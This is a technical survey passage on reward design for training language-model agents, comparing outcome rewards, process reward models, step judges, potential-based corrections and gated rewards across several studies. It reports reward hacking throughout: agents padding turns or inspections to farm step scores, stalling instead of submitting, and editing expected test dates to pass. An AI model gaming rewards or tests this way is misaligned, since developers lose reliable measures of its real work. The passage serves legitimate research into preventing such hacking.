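Every attempt starts from the same state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all of them. If the developer also sets the potential to zero at the end, all attempts get the same total step reward, and only their outcome rewards can differ. Any reward the agent gained by inflating the judge's estimate along the way is then subtracted by the end. If the final potential is not set to zero, the agent could gain by finishing in a state that the judge overrates.

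*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts two hacks of simpler step rewards. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated. A potential based on distance would have taken back the bicycle's reward each time it turned away from the goal.

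Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added step reward can make a worse policy optimal. Giving each bonus only once doesn't avoid this problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory gets the most total reward.

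### Subtracting each solution's own average

PRM scores don't usually come as differences in a potential. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, give a simple way to convert them. If $F_t$ is the PRM's score for step $t$ and $\bar{F}$ is the mean score in that trajectory, the corrected score with no discounting is

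$$F'_t = F_t - \bar{F}$$

The corrected scores always sum to zero. In the example, the honest solution's scores become +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and −0.05. The padded solution gets twelve zeros, and the empty one gets a single zero. With 1 point for a correct answer, the honest solution totals 1 and the other two total 0. The scores still distinguish better steps from worse ones within the honest solution, but they no longer affect its total. A correct solution with twelve extra steps would also total 1, so the correction removes the reward for padding without penalising it.

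Subtracting the average over all solutions, as Hou and colleagues did, doesn't have the same effect, because a solution whose steps score above that average still gains by adding more such steps.

Forbes and colleagues tested the correction on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning is labeled +1 or −1, and each solution is marked by whether its answer was correct. For every question, they calculated which solutions would earn the highest total reward under different rules. One rule was a second correction, ADOPS, which adjusts the step scores only where they would otherwise stop the correct solutions from ranking first.

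| Reward | Correct, ranked first | Correct, not first | Wrong, ranked first | Wrong, not first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Every correct solution should tie for first, and no wrong solution should rank first. By that standard, the original scores misranked 48% of the solutions. An error matters less when a correct solution misses first place because another correct solution has more approved steps, since this encourages length but not wrong answers. The 3.2% is more worrying because it means that 30% of the solutions ranked first were wrong. Delta still misranked some solutions because its total depends on the first step's score, which the model can influence.

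The team analyzed existing solutions and didn't train a model with any of these rewards. The table therefore shows how often the original scores created an incentive to hack, not how often a model would have learned to hack. The zeros for the mean-subtracted scores follow from the arithmetic, because a total that contains only the outcome reward can't misrank a correct solution.

### What the proof assumes

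The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that training will find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a bonus for exploring in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where rewards are very rare, and tried several corrections that preserve the best policy. Agents trained with earlier corrections did no better than those with the uncorrected bonus, and only the paper's own method, ADOPS, improved on it. A correction that removes the incentive to hack can also remove some of the guidance that made the step reward useful.

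For tasks with many turns, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) lists the conditions more exactly. The potential can depend on the whole history, but it must be bounded and end at zero. The step rewards must use the same discount as the rest of the reward, and there must be an outcome reward. If a developer trains on step scores because the task has no final check, the proof therefore does not apply.

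Subtracting the mean could still encourage padding, depending on how the training method assigns credit. Suppose an agent's first turn scored 0.5. It can now do useful work that also scores 0.5, or pad by re-running passing tests, which scores 0.9. If it does the useful work, the mean is 0.5 and both turns get zero. If it re-runs the tests, the mean is 0.7, so the first turn gets −0.2 and the re-run gets +0.2. The total is zero either way, as the proof requires. But GRPO's process version credits a turn only with its own score and those of later turns. The re-run is therefore credited with +0.2 and the useful work with zero, while the −0.2 counts only toward the first turn, which the agent has already taken. If the developer instead credits every turn with the whole total, the step scores cancel out and have no effect.

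Potentials that depend only on the history so far avoid this problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one of the team's earlier corrections preserves the best policy only if the original step reward doesn't depend on later actions, a condition that a mean over the whole attempt fails. The 2026 version relaxes a related condition on when the correction can subtract reward. *TACO* (2026) uses potential-style rewards for agents with tools, under GRPO's normalisation and with an imperfect estimate of the agent's progress. It appropriately treats the theorem as support for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole training method.

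The proof also takes the outcome reward as given. If the leap-year agent can pass by changing the expected dates in the test file, that policy already earns the maximum outcome reward, so a correction that preserves the best policies will also preserve this one.

The correction can even remove a deterrent. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing the tests plus the mean step score. An honest repair that averages 0.8 earns 1.8. An attempt that edits the tests might average only 0.5, because the judge scores the edit very low, and so earn 1.5. After the correction, both attempts total 1. This removes the agent's reason to pad, but also the effect of the judge's low score for the edit. To discourage the edit, the developer needs a step score that can lower the reward of an attempt that passes the tests, as the penalty from Qwen's monitor does. But such a score can change which policy is best, so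 the guarantee no longer applies.

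## Outcome reward with and without a step judge on the same tasks

A step judge can steer an agent away from bad habits or teach it new ones, and formulas alone don't settle which effect is larger on a long task. The direct test is to train the same model on the same tasks with and without the judge. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reports the clearest such comparison, in which agents edited film trailers. When the judge's scores counted throughout training, the agent spent its turns gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before finishing. The agent did better than one trained on outcomes alone when the researchers phased the scores out partway through. Three other papers compare rewards for agents but measure only how often the agents succeeded, not how often they hacked.

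### Four kinds of editing task

The researchers took 49 films and their released trailers, and divided the work of making a trailer into four kinds of task.

| Task type | What the agent does | What determines the outcome score | Turns taken by the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the clips that belong in one stretch of the trailer | Overlap with the clips in the real trailer | 22 |
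| Narrative Sequencing | Puts the chosen clips in order | Agreement with the real order | 15 |
| Rough Cut | Decides where each clip starts and stops | A timing formula (40%) and a model judge (60%) | 22 |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | A model judge | 87 |

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. It had a command line, eight tools for viewing frames and analysing sound, and at most 100 turns. An attempt that produced no valid edit scored zero. The researchers trained the model for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films. Each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. They ran each trained model four times on 81 validation tasks from the other six films and averaged the scores.

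Two Google models did the judging. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the finished edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the turns. Using separate models means that a quirk of the step judge isn't automatically a quirk of the outcome judge as well, though two models from one developer may share some preferences. The step judge gave each turn +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers averaged three such votes to get the turn's score, $r_{i,t}$. The advantage for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ was

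$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is GRPO's usual advantage for the final result, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores that attempts at the same task got on their own turn $t$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the step judge matters.

One model trained with $\lambda = 0$, so only outcomes counted. A second kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. For a third, the researchers held the weight at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero over the next ten updates, following the curve

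$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u - 20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. The weight falls quickly at first. By update 25 it is 0.0625, an eighth of its original value, and for the last 20 updates the model learned from outcomes alone.

### More inspection, fewer finished edits

| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed step weight | Decayed step weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection score | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
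| Narrative Sequencing score | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut score | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut score | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| **Score on all tasks** | **0.284** | **0.413** | **0.334** | **0.447** |
| Attempts cut off by a budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
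| Images viewed per attempt | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |

The agent trained with the fixed weight made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone, and 44.1% of its attempts hit a limit on turns, context or output. On Narrative Sequencing, which involves putting a handful of clips in order, the untrained model took 15 turns, the outcome-only agent took 32, and the fixed-weight agent took 85. On Content Selection, the fixed-weight agent did worse than the untrained model. It scored 0.482, barely above the 0.478 that an agent would get by selecting every clip without looking at any.

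Early in training, the judge seemed to help, as the agent looked at more of the footage and used its tools better. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The researchers suggest that the agent began to overuse behaviour that had been useful in moderation, until it used up the budget it needed to finish.

The judge's grading rules help explain this. Under the rules, a turn earned +1 if it produced new, relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit. Routine file operations earned 0, and valid output alone deserved no credit. A judge following these rules would probably reward looking at one more clip but not saving the answer. The rules penalised repetition only when the agent ran exactly the same command three turns in a row, got matching output each time and was plainly redoing finished work, so an agent could avoid the penalty by moving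 to a slightly different frame each time.

The reward formula adds to the problem because it compares an agent that finishes with agents that are still looking. It subtracts the average step score at each turn number, so extra turns don't automatically add up to a larger reward, as they do when step scores are summed. But suppose that on turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect another clip and get +1, while the eighth saves its answer and gets 0. The step part of the eighth attempt's advantage is then −2.47, or −1.24 after weighting. If four of the eight attempts end with a good edit and the other four fail, a good edit adds 0.94 to an attempt's advantage. Even if the eighth attempt is one of the four good ones, its total advantage at turn 30 is −0.30, so training makes the agent *less* likely to save its answer at that point. The paper doesn't break down step scores by kind of action, so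 this example shows how the incentive could arise but doesn't prove that it was the cause.

Tool calls per turn also rose, from 1.2 for the outcome-only agent to 2.0 for the fixed-weight agent. The judge scored whole turns, so an agent could improve its chance of a +1 by packing several inspections into one turn.

The fixed-weight agent also wrote more reasoning than the outcome-only agent (761 characters per turn compared with 618). This is less likely to be part of the hack, because the researchers hid the model's separate reasoning from the step judge. The decayed-weight agent wrote the most (1,035 characters per turn) and still completed most of its attempts.

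### Phasing out the judge

The researchers started the decayed run from a saved copy of the fixed-weight run, so the two models with a step judge shared their first 20 updates. The difference between their final scores, 0.447 and 0.334, arose in the last 30 updates. This is fairly convincing evidence that leaving the judge on lowered the score, because a bad start by chance would have affected both models.

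Once the step judge's weight decays to zero, an agent gains no reward from high step scores, so step hacking in the strict sense stops. But the habits those scores rewarded can persist. After 20 updates on outcomes alone, the decayed-weight agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and a budget still cut off 6.2% of its attempts. Some of the extra work was useful, but not on Rough Cut, where the agent took 54 turns, compared with 38 for the outcome-only agent, and scored slightly lower. An outcome reward discourages needless inspection only when the inspection leaves the agent too little budget to finish.

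A developer using this method has to know when to start the decay. The researchers chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing outcome reward fall in the fixed-weight run, so they had already trained one model that hacked. A developer with a trustworthy outcome score could watch for the same fall and lower the weight then. Without such a score, the developer would have no safe signal for when to phase out the step scores, and the agent would have nothing to learn from once they were gone. DeepSeek's developers limited their model's exposure to learned preference graders by using them only near the end of training, rather than at the beginning. Gating, which counts step scores only when the outcome is acceptable, also avoids rewarding unfinished work, and it doesn't depend on choosing the right moment.

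### Why the judge helped on the longest tasks

Fine Cut was the only type on which the fixed-weight agent beat the outcome-only agent, by 0.239 to 0.201. On the other three types, its hacking led to lower scores. The decayed-weight agent scored 0.293 on Fine Cut, and nearly all of its overall lead over the outcome-only agent came from that type. On the other three, the decayed-weight agent averaged 0.568 and the outcome-only agent averaged 0.559.

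The researchers' explanation is that long attempts mix good and bad turns. They had the step judge label every turn in one set of the untrained model's attempts as positive, neutral or negative, and calculated

$$\text{mixing} = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The result is 0 if all the non-neutral turns are of one kind and 1 if they are evenly split. In the forty-turn bug fix, if the judge disliked the 14 turns spent on time zones, liked 20 others and was neutral about the remaining 6, mixing would be 28/34, or 0.82. Fine Cut's average was 0.651, and the other types ranged from 0.297 to 0.390. On Content Selection, 55% of turns were positive and only 9% negative, so giving a whole attempt the same credit did little harm. On Fine Cut, 17% were positive and 36% negative. An outcome reward would reinforce many bad turns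 whenever an attempt went well.

This account fits the results, but it rests on only four task types, and Fine Cut differs from the others in more than mixing. The labels also came from the same judge whose usefulness they are supposed to explain. Attempt length is another possible explanation. On Fine Cut, the untrained model took 87 turns, the agent trained only on outcomes took 65, and the fixed-weight agent took 85. A reward for continued inspection is less harmful on a task that needs a long attempt anyway, and it may have kept the agent from submitting a quick, mediocre edit. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model took the most turns and had the lowest score.

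The researchers trained each arm only once, all with the same random seed. They repeated the evaluation four times, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but doesn't show how much the result would change if they trained the model again. The jump in unfinished attempts from 0.3% to 44.1% is too large to be chance. The fixed weight's lead of 0.038 on Fine Cut, measured on 26 tasks, could easily be chance. The decayed weight's lead of 0.092 is more credible but still needs repeating.

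### What the editing scores don't settle

The study gives strong evidence of step hacking but doesn't measure how often it happened. The 44.1% of attempts that hit a limit isn't a hacking rate, because the agent may have saved an acceptable edit before being stopped in some of them, and may have padded its step scores in some of the attempts that finished. To count step hacks, someone would have to read the attempts and decide which inspections served a purpose.

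The researchers also did not measure outcome hacking separately. On Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing there was little opportunity for it, because a fixed formula set the score, the answers were outside the agent's workspace, and the agent had no network access. Fine Cut is more exposed because Gemini 3.1 Pro both supplied the outcome reward in training and graded the validation tasks, so an agent that had learned to exploit that judge would have scored well on both. The grading instructions require the judge to assess the rendered video and not the agent's description of it, which guards against one obvious trick. Still, the step judge helped most on Fine Cut, where the scores are hardest to trust. Blind ratings by human editors would have measured success independently.

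One result suggests that a step judge might reduce corner-cutting. The outcome-only agent submitted 4.6% of its attempts without viewing any images, compared with 0.3% for the fixed-weight agent and none for the decayed-weight agent. Skipping the images isn't necessarily a hack, because an agent could put some clips in order from their dialogue. But it is the kind of shortcut that a judge reading each turn can detect even when it doesn't affect the final score.

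### The step rewards already inside GRPO

If long attempts need credit for individual turns, GRPO may already provide some of it. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that training with GRPO on outcomes alone is equivalent to training with a particular step reward. The proof covers a common version of GRPO that weights every token equally and makes one update per batch of attempts.

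The idea is that attempts at the same task often begin with the same words. Suppose that eight attempts at the leap-year bug include two that pass, and that four of the eight, including both passes, open with an identical first turn. As before, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The shared opening is the same text in the same context all four times, so its total push from training is

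$$2(1.73) + 2(-0.58) = 2.31$$

or +0.58 per attempt. A developer would get the same number by giving the opening a step reward of 0.5, the share of attempts starting that way that passed, and comparing it with the group average of 0.25. GRPO therefore treats a good opening as better than average even in the two attempts that later failed. After the attempts diverge, each remaining token gets the credit for its own attempt's outcome and nothing finer.

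Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured how often its attempts at the same problem overlapped. With six attempts per problem, at least some attempts shared an opening in 99.8% of groups, and with 36 attempts, they did in every group. The overlap grew during training as the model's answers became more alike. A group counts even if the shared opening is only a few words long, so these figures don't mean that most of each solution got step-level credit.

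On a long agent task, the hidden step reward probably disappears early, because it requires two attempts to match token for token, and a small difference in the first command permanently ends the match. The labels for Choudhury's AgentPRM had the same weakness late in a game. The equivalence therefore doesn't make an explicit step judge redundant on something like Fine Cut.

The hidden reward can also be misleading. In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six attempts share an opening, and their outcome rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The other three get 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, which is below the group's 0.42, so training discourages it even though it led to the best result. This effect is tripled because the opening appears in three attempts. Their remedy, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. (This $\lambda$ is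 unrelated to the weight on a step judge.) On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average score of the Qwen-based model from 0.484 to 0.558 in one setting and from 0.539 to 0.574 in another. With a small Llama model, it helped in one setting and made almost no difference in the other.

None of these experiments measured hacking, but the proof implies that padding earns nothing extra, because the hidden step reward is an average of outcomes. For the same reason, it doesn't protect against outcome hacking. If the attempts that pass have changed the expected dates in the test file, the hidden reward is higher for the opening steps that led to that edit. Calling GRPO a process reward method doesn't change the training or the hacks that result from it.

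### Outcome rewards with more attempts

A different objection to step judges is that outcome-only training looks weak because developers do it badly. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Explore More, Drift Less* with a training recipe called CANOPY. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The agent writes and runs code to carry out a user's request, and hidden tests then check the state of the apps. Attempts averaged about 42 turns, similar to the shorter kinds of trailer editing.

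Their first diagnosis is that agents get too few attempts at each task. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO needs both a pass and a failure in a group to learn from it. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

On a hard task where each attempt has a 5% chance of success ($p = 0.05$), the chance of at least one success is 34% in a group of 8 attempts and 81% in a group of 32. Pu and colleagues argue that other researchers found hard tasks harmful, and turned to step rewards, because their groups were too small.

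The second diagnosis is that the agent's behaviour narrows too much when it trains repeatedly on a small set of tasks. CANOPY counters this by penalising movement away from the original model and by using each batch of attempts for only one update. It also rewards an attempt only if every test passes, on the grounds that partial or step-level credit would train the agent towards an imperfect measure of success.

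With this recipe, Qwen3-14B passed 79.5% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. When the researchers allowed more turns at test time, it scored 86.9% in a single run, the top score on the public leaderboard in February 2026. The untrained model scored 32.4% with the extra turns. A similar recipe raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%.

The team also retrained the AppWorld agent with one part of the recipe changed at a time.

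| Change to the recipe | Effect on success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| No tasks from the hardest level | −6.0 |
| Averaging the loss within each attempt first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | −1.8 |

The last row comes closest to testing step rewards, but partial credit for tests is still an outcome reward because it scores only the end state. No version of CANOPY used a step judge, so the claim that outcome rewards can suffice depends on comparing CANOPY with other teams' published results, which used different models and software. These comparisons are fragile because results can depend on the software. Similar training stalled at about 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilised the server that ran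 the simulated apps, and comparable recipes later reached 73–74%. Each row in the table is also a single training run, and the version with 8 attempts per task saw only a quarter as many attempts in total.

The editing study used groups of 8, which a supporter of CANOPY could argue was too small for a fair test of outcome-only training on Fine Cut. That may be true, but the starvation argument is weaker there because editing scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so eight attempts would seldom all get the same score. A larger group might still have helped by making the comparison less noisy, but nobody has tried it. Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a program can check, which would exclude Fine Cut. Outcome-only training also did well on the editing tasks that were graded by a formula.

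The CANOPY team didn't check for hacking, so its results give no direct evidence about it. The AppWorld gains carried over to unfamiliar tasks, which rules out memorised answers as the main explanation but not shortcuts that work on many tasks. The SWE-bench result needs more caution. The team removed from training every repository that appears in the benchmark, so the model couldn't practise on the same projects, but the paper doesn't report whether agents looked up fixes during their attempts. In the Qwen Team's unmonitored run, more than half of the passes on SWE-bench had used a known shortcut.

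Larger groups could also either reduce or increase hacking. Suppose 5% of attempts at a hard task pass honestly and 1% pass by a hack. Going from 8 attempts per group to 32 raises the chance that a group contains an honest pass from 34% to 81%, so a hack is less often the only pass to learn from. It also raises the chance that the group contains a hack from 8% to 27%. An outcome reward credits both kinds of pass equally, so larger groups reduce hacking only if the environment has few shortcuts.

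### Gains from step scores on shorter tasks

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, did train agents with and without a step judge, and the judge helped. Their judge looks at each action together with what happened next, such as an error message or a change on the screen. The reward for a step is

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

where $o$ is the outcome of the whole attempt and $r_1, \dots, r_m$ are the judge's votes on that step. As in the editing study, the method then compares steps with the same number across attempts.

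The researchers tested outcome rewards with and without a step judge in two settings. A 4-billion-parameter model that could call tools scored 0.25 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with both rewards and 0.19 with outcome rewards alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is equivalent to about two problems. An 8-billion-parameter model that operated a computer through its screen scored 0.33 with both rewards and 0.31 with outcome rewards alone. This is weak evidence, because the difference is small and the researchers evaluated the agent on its training tasks.

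Under this reward, the judge's step score can outweigh the outcome. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a step that the judge rates good in a failed attempt earns 1, while one that it rates bad in a successful attempt earns 0. The judge's weight never decreased, yet Wang and colleagues report no collapse. Shorter tasks are a likely reason. Their screen agent could take at most 30 turns, which left less room for padding than the trailer editor's 100. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference, because the screen agent trained on about 7,700 attempts and their tool-calling agent on about 64,000, whereas the editor's outcome reward began to fall after fewer than 4,000.

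The agents may also have padded their work without lowering their success rates. The paper compares final performance and doesn't report whether step scores kept rising after success levelled off, or how many steps were useless. It therefore shows that a permanent step judge can improve an agent, but it doesn't rule out that the agent hacked the judge.

A related experiment in the same paper did produce runaway length. The researchers trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen a hint about how to improve. When the outcome reward had too little influence on training, responses grew longer until 50% of them hit the length limit, or 20% when the researchers capped how much any hint could influence training. Hints aren't step scores, but the failure resembles the trailer editor's, since in both cases detailed feedback led the model to do more and more until it reached a limit.

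### Search agents trained on recorded comparisons

In *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of reward for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Their process-trained agent, ReasonRAG, gave exactly the right answer 34.4% of the time across five benchmarks after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with 32.8% for Search-R1, an outcome-trained agent that trained on 90,000.

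The step scores came from the correct answers, not from a judge's opinion. To score a partial attempt, the researchers completed it $k$ times and calculated

$$Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\alpha^{n_j}$$

where $v_j$ is how well the $j$-th completion's answer matched the correct one, $n_j$ is its total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. A value below 1 penalises long routes. With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, a correct answer is worth 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five. The trailer editor's step reward had no such charge for extra turns.

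The two agents differed in more than their rewards. Search-R1 learned by RL from its own attempts. ReasonRAG learned from 13,289 pairs of better and worse steps written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. It used direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better step in each pair relative to the worse one. ReasonRAG's advantage could therefore come from the step scores, the training method or the quality of GPT-4o's examples.

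Zhang and colleagues ran controls that narrow this down. Training the model only to imitate the better steps raised exact answers from 22.0% to 23.9%, so copying GPT-4o wasn't enough. Outcome-based RL on the same 5,000 questions gave 21.3%, and doubling the questions raised this to 32.0%. The process-trained agent clearly needed fewer questions, but preparing them took many completions by a stronger model. The experiment also never used step scores in RL or outcome scores with recorded pairs, either of which would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

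ReasonRAG is even less informative about hacking, because its agent had no chance to adapt to the step scores. The researchers calculated every score before training began, from GPT-4o's attempts. An agent trained on a fixed set of pairs can pick up only the mistakes already in the data. Fixed pairs may therefore be a safer way to use step scores, but the agent learns nothing from its own new behaviour. The tasks were also short, at one to five rounds each, so even an agent trained by RL would have had little room to add unnecessary steps.

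## Step rewards that count only when the outcome is acceptable

The trailer-editing agent could collect step rewards in attempts it never finished. Gating prevents this by counting step rewards only when the outcome meets a condition. The condition can be as loose as submitting any patch or as strict as passing every test, and the choice affects which hacks still earn reward.

### Why an agent would never submit

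Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to fix real GitHub issues. The agent had at most 15 turns per attempt and could end it earlier by calling a Submit tool. The outcome reward was −2 if the agent never submitted, −1 if it submitted an empty patch, 0 if the patch failed the tests and 10 if the patch passed.

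Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 points: 0.1 for a well-formed action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or Submit (or 0.1 for a web search). Simple rules could check all of these criteria, but meeting them didn't show that the turn had helped. An agent could earn 6 points over 15 turns without working on the bug.

The researchers' method, Gated Reward Accumulation, sets the step rewards to zero unless the outcome is good enough:

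$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{out}} \ge g]\sum_t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the step reward for turn $t$ and $g$ is the threshold, here 0. The table shows the most that an agent could earn for four kinds of attempt.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Total with plain addition | Total with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 15 turns, never submits | −2 | 6.0 | +4.0 | −2 |
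| Submits an empty patch on turn 8 | −1 | 3.2 | +2.2 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch on turn 8 | 0 | 3.2 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Submits a passing patch on turn 8 | 10 | 3.2 | +13.2 | +13.2 |

With plain addition, submitting on turn 8 gives a higher expected reward than stalling only if the patch has more than an 8% chance of passing. This model solved 0.2% of issues before RL, so stalling gave it more reward. It could have gotten even more by stalling and then submitting on turn 15, but in training it stopped submitting.

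The gate makes stalling the worst option, but an agent can still earn 6 points for a useless patch by changing one line, running harmless commands until the last turn and then submitting. The paper's formula would prevent this, because it also closes the gate when the outcome reward equals the threshold. However, the paper's prose and its tests of other thresholds treat a failing patch as acceptable.

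### More submissions, but no more fixes

The researchers trained the model with and without the gate and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues.

| RL steps | Submitted, plain addition | Changed the code, plain addition | Submitted, gated | Changed the code, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 47.6% | 19.6% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 67.0% | 23.8% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 79.0% | 22.2% |
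| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 93.8% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 80.6% | 17.2% |

The figures are averages over three random seeds, so the collapse under plain addition was not one unlucky run. The total reward kept rising as the outcome reward fell. In one attempt, the agent spent many turns searching for a file that the issue had already named. The study doesn't count such hacks. Although 98.6% of attempts ended without a submission, that figure isn't a hacking rate, because 52.4% had ended that way before RL.

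In this study, gating prevented the collapse, but the gated model didn't learn to fix bugs. It solved 0.2% of the issues at every checkpoint, the same as before RL. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, solved 16.4% with the same tools. At the gated model's peak, the agent submitted the repository unchanged in 71.4% of all attempts. An empty patch earns −1 instead of −2, so the agent had mostly learned to avoid the larger penalty.

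No run used outcome rewards alone. In the closest one, step rewards counted only when the patch passed, which almost never happened. Submissions and code changes still increased, but more slowly than when step rewards counted for any submission. The step rewards therefore seem to have sped up learning a little, and most of the benefit of gating them seems to have come from preventing the damage they caused.

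### Requiring a correct answer

Other developers give step rewards only when the result is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that earned separate points for correct answers and for good behaviour. By training step 1302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The text argues that changing the weights of the two rewards would only move the hack elsewhere, because the agent could still earn behaviour points without a right answer. Giving behaviour points only for correct answers stopped the hack.

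*LongTraceRL* (2026) tested this condition on questions about long documents, with an extra reward for meeting a rubric. Models averaged 59.0 when only correct answers could earn the rubric reward and 57.1 when every answer could. The second model ended with a higher combined reward, even though its outcome and rubric rewards were both lower, because wrong answers also earned rubric points. The paper reports that this pushed the model towards listing names from the documents that resembled the expected ones, but it doesn't report how many answers did so.

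A strict gate can also guarantee that no failure scores higher than a success. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write tests that expose bugs. A test earned one point for triggering the bug and another for predicting the correct output, and step scores counted only if it did both, so a success earned at least 2 points and a failure at most 1. The 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with 25.9% for a competing model trained on outcome rewards. But it also learned from corrected near misses, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone.

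The drawback is that few attempts at hard tasks meet a strict outcome requirement, so the agent seldom gets step rewards. When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome reward gives no guidance, and the agent gets no step rewards to make up for it.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reversed the condition. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, their method is ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM. It uses the PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores,

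$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

which the method normalises against the same sums for all the other steps in the group.

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset. After one pass through the data, it still failed every attempt on 39.9%. The researchers compared several ways of training this model. The averages below give six mathematics benchmarks equal weight.

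| What the model was rewarded for | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when all attempts fail | 27.8% |

Gating the step rewards mattered more than how the step scores were combined. Even the product of step scores, which did great damage on its own, beat outcome-only training once it was gated. The paper's headline gains over outcome-only training, about 20% and 12%, are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by only 3.0 percentage points for the small model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On AIME, the larger model solved one more problem than it did with outcome-only training.

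To measure hacking, the researchers counted wrong answers that the PRM scored highly on problems where the model had failed every attempt. VeriGate produced far fewer of these than training on the product of scores did, and at strict cutoffs it came close to outcome-only training. The researchers also scored the answers with a second PRM not used in training. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the PRM used in training and 0.03 from the second one, while VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap suggests that VeriGate exploited its grader less. But both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so VeriGate's higher score from the second PRM had not yet translated into more right answers.

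Agrawal, Liu and Huang also proved that adding the same amount to every $c_{i,j}$, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves training unchanged. This rules out some hacks but not padding. If the PRM scores every step 0.1 too high, the first step of a four-step solution gains 0.4 and the first step of a twelve-step solution gains 1.2. So when every attempt fails, a longer wrong solution can still get more credit than a shorter one.

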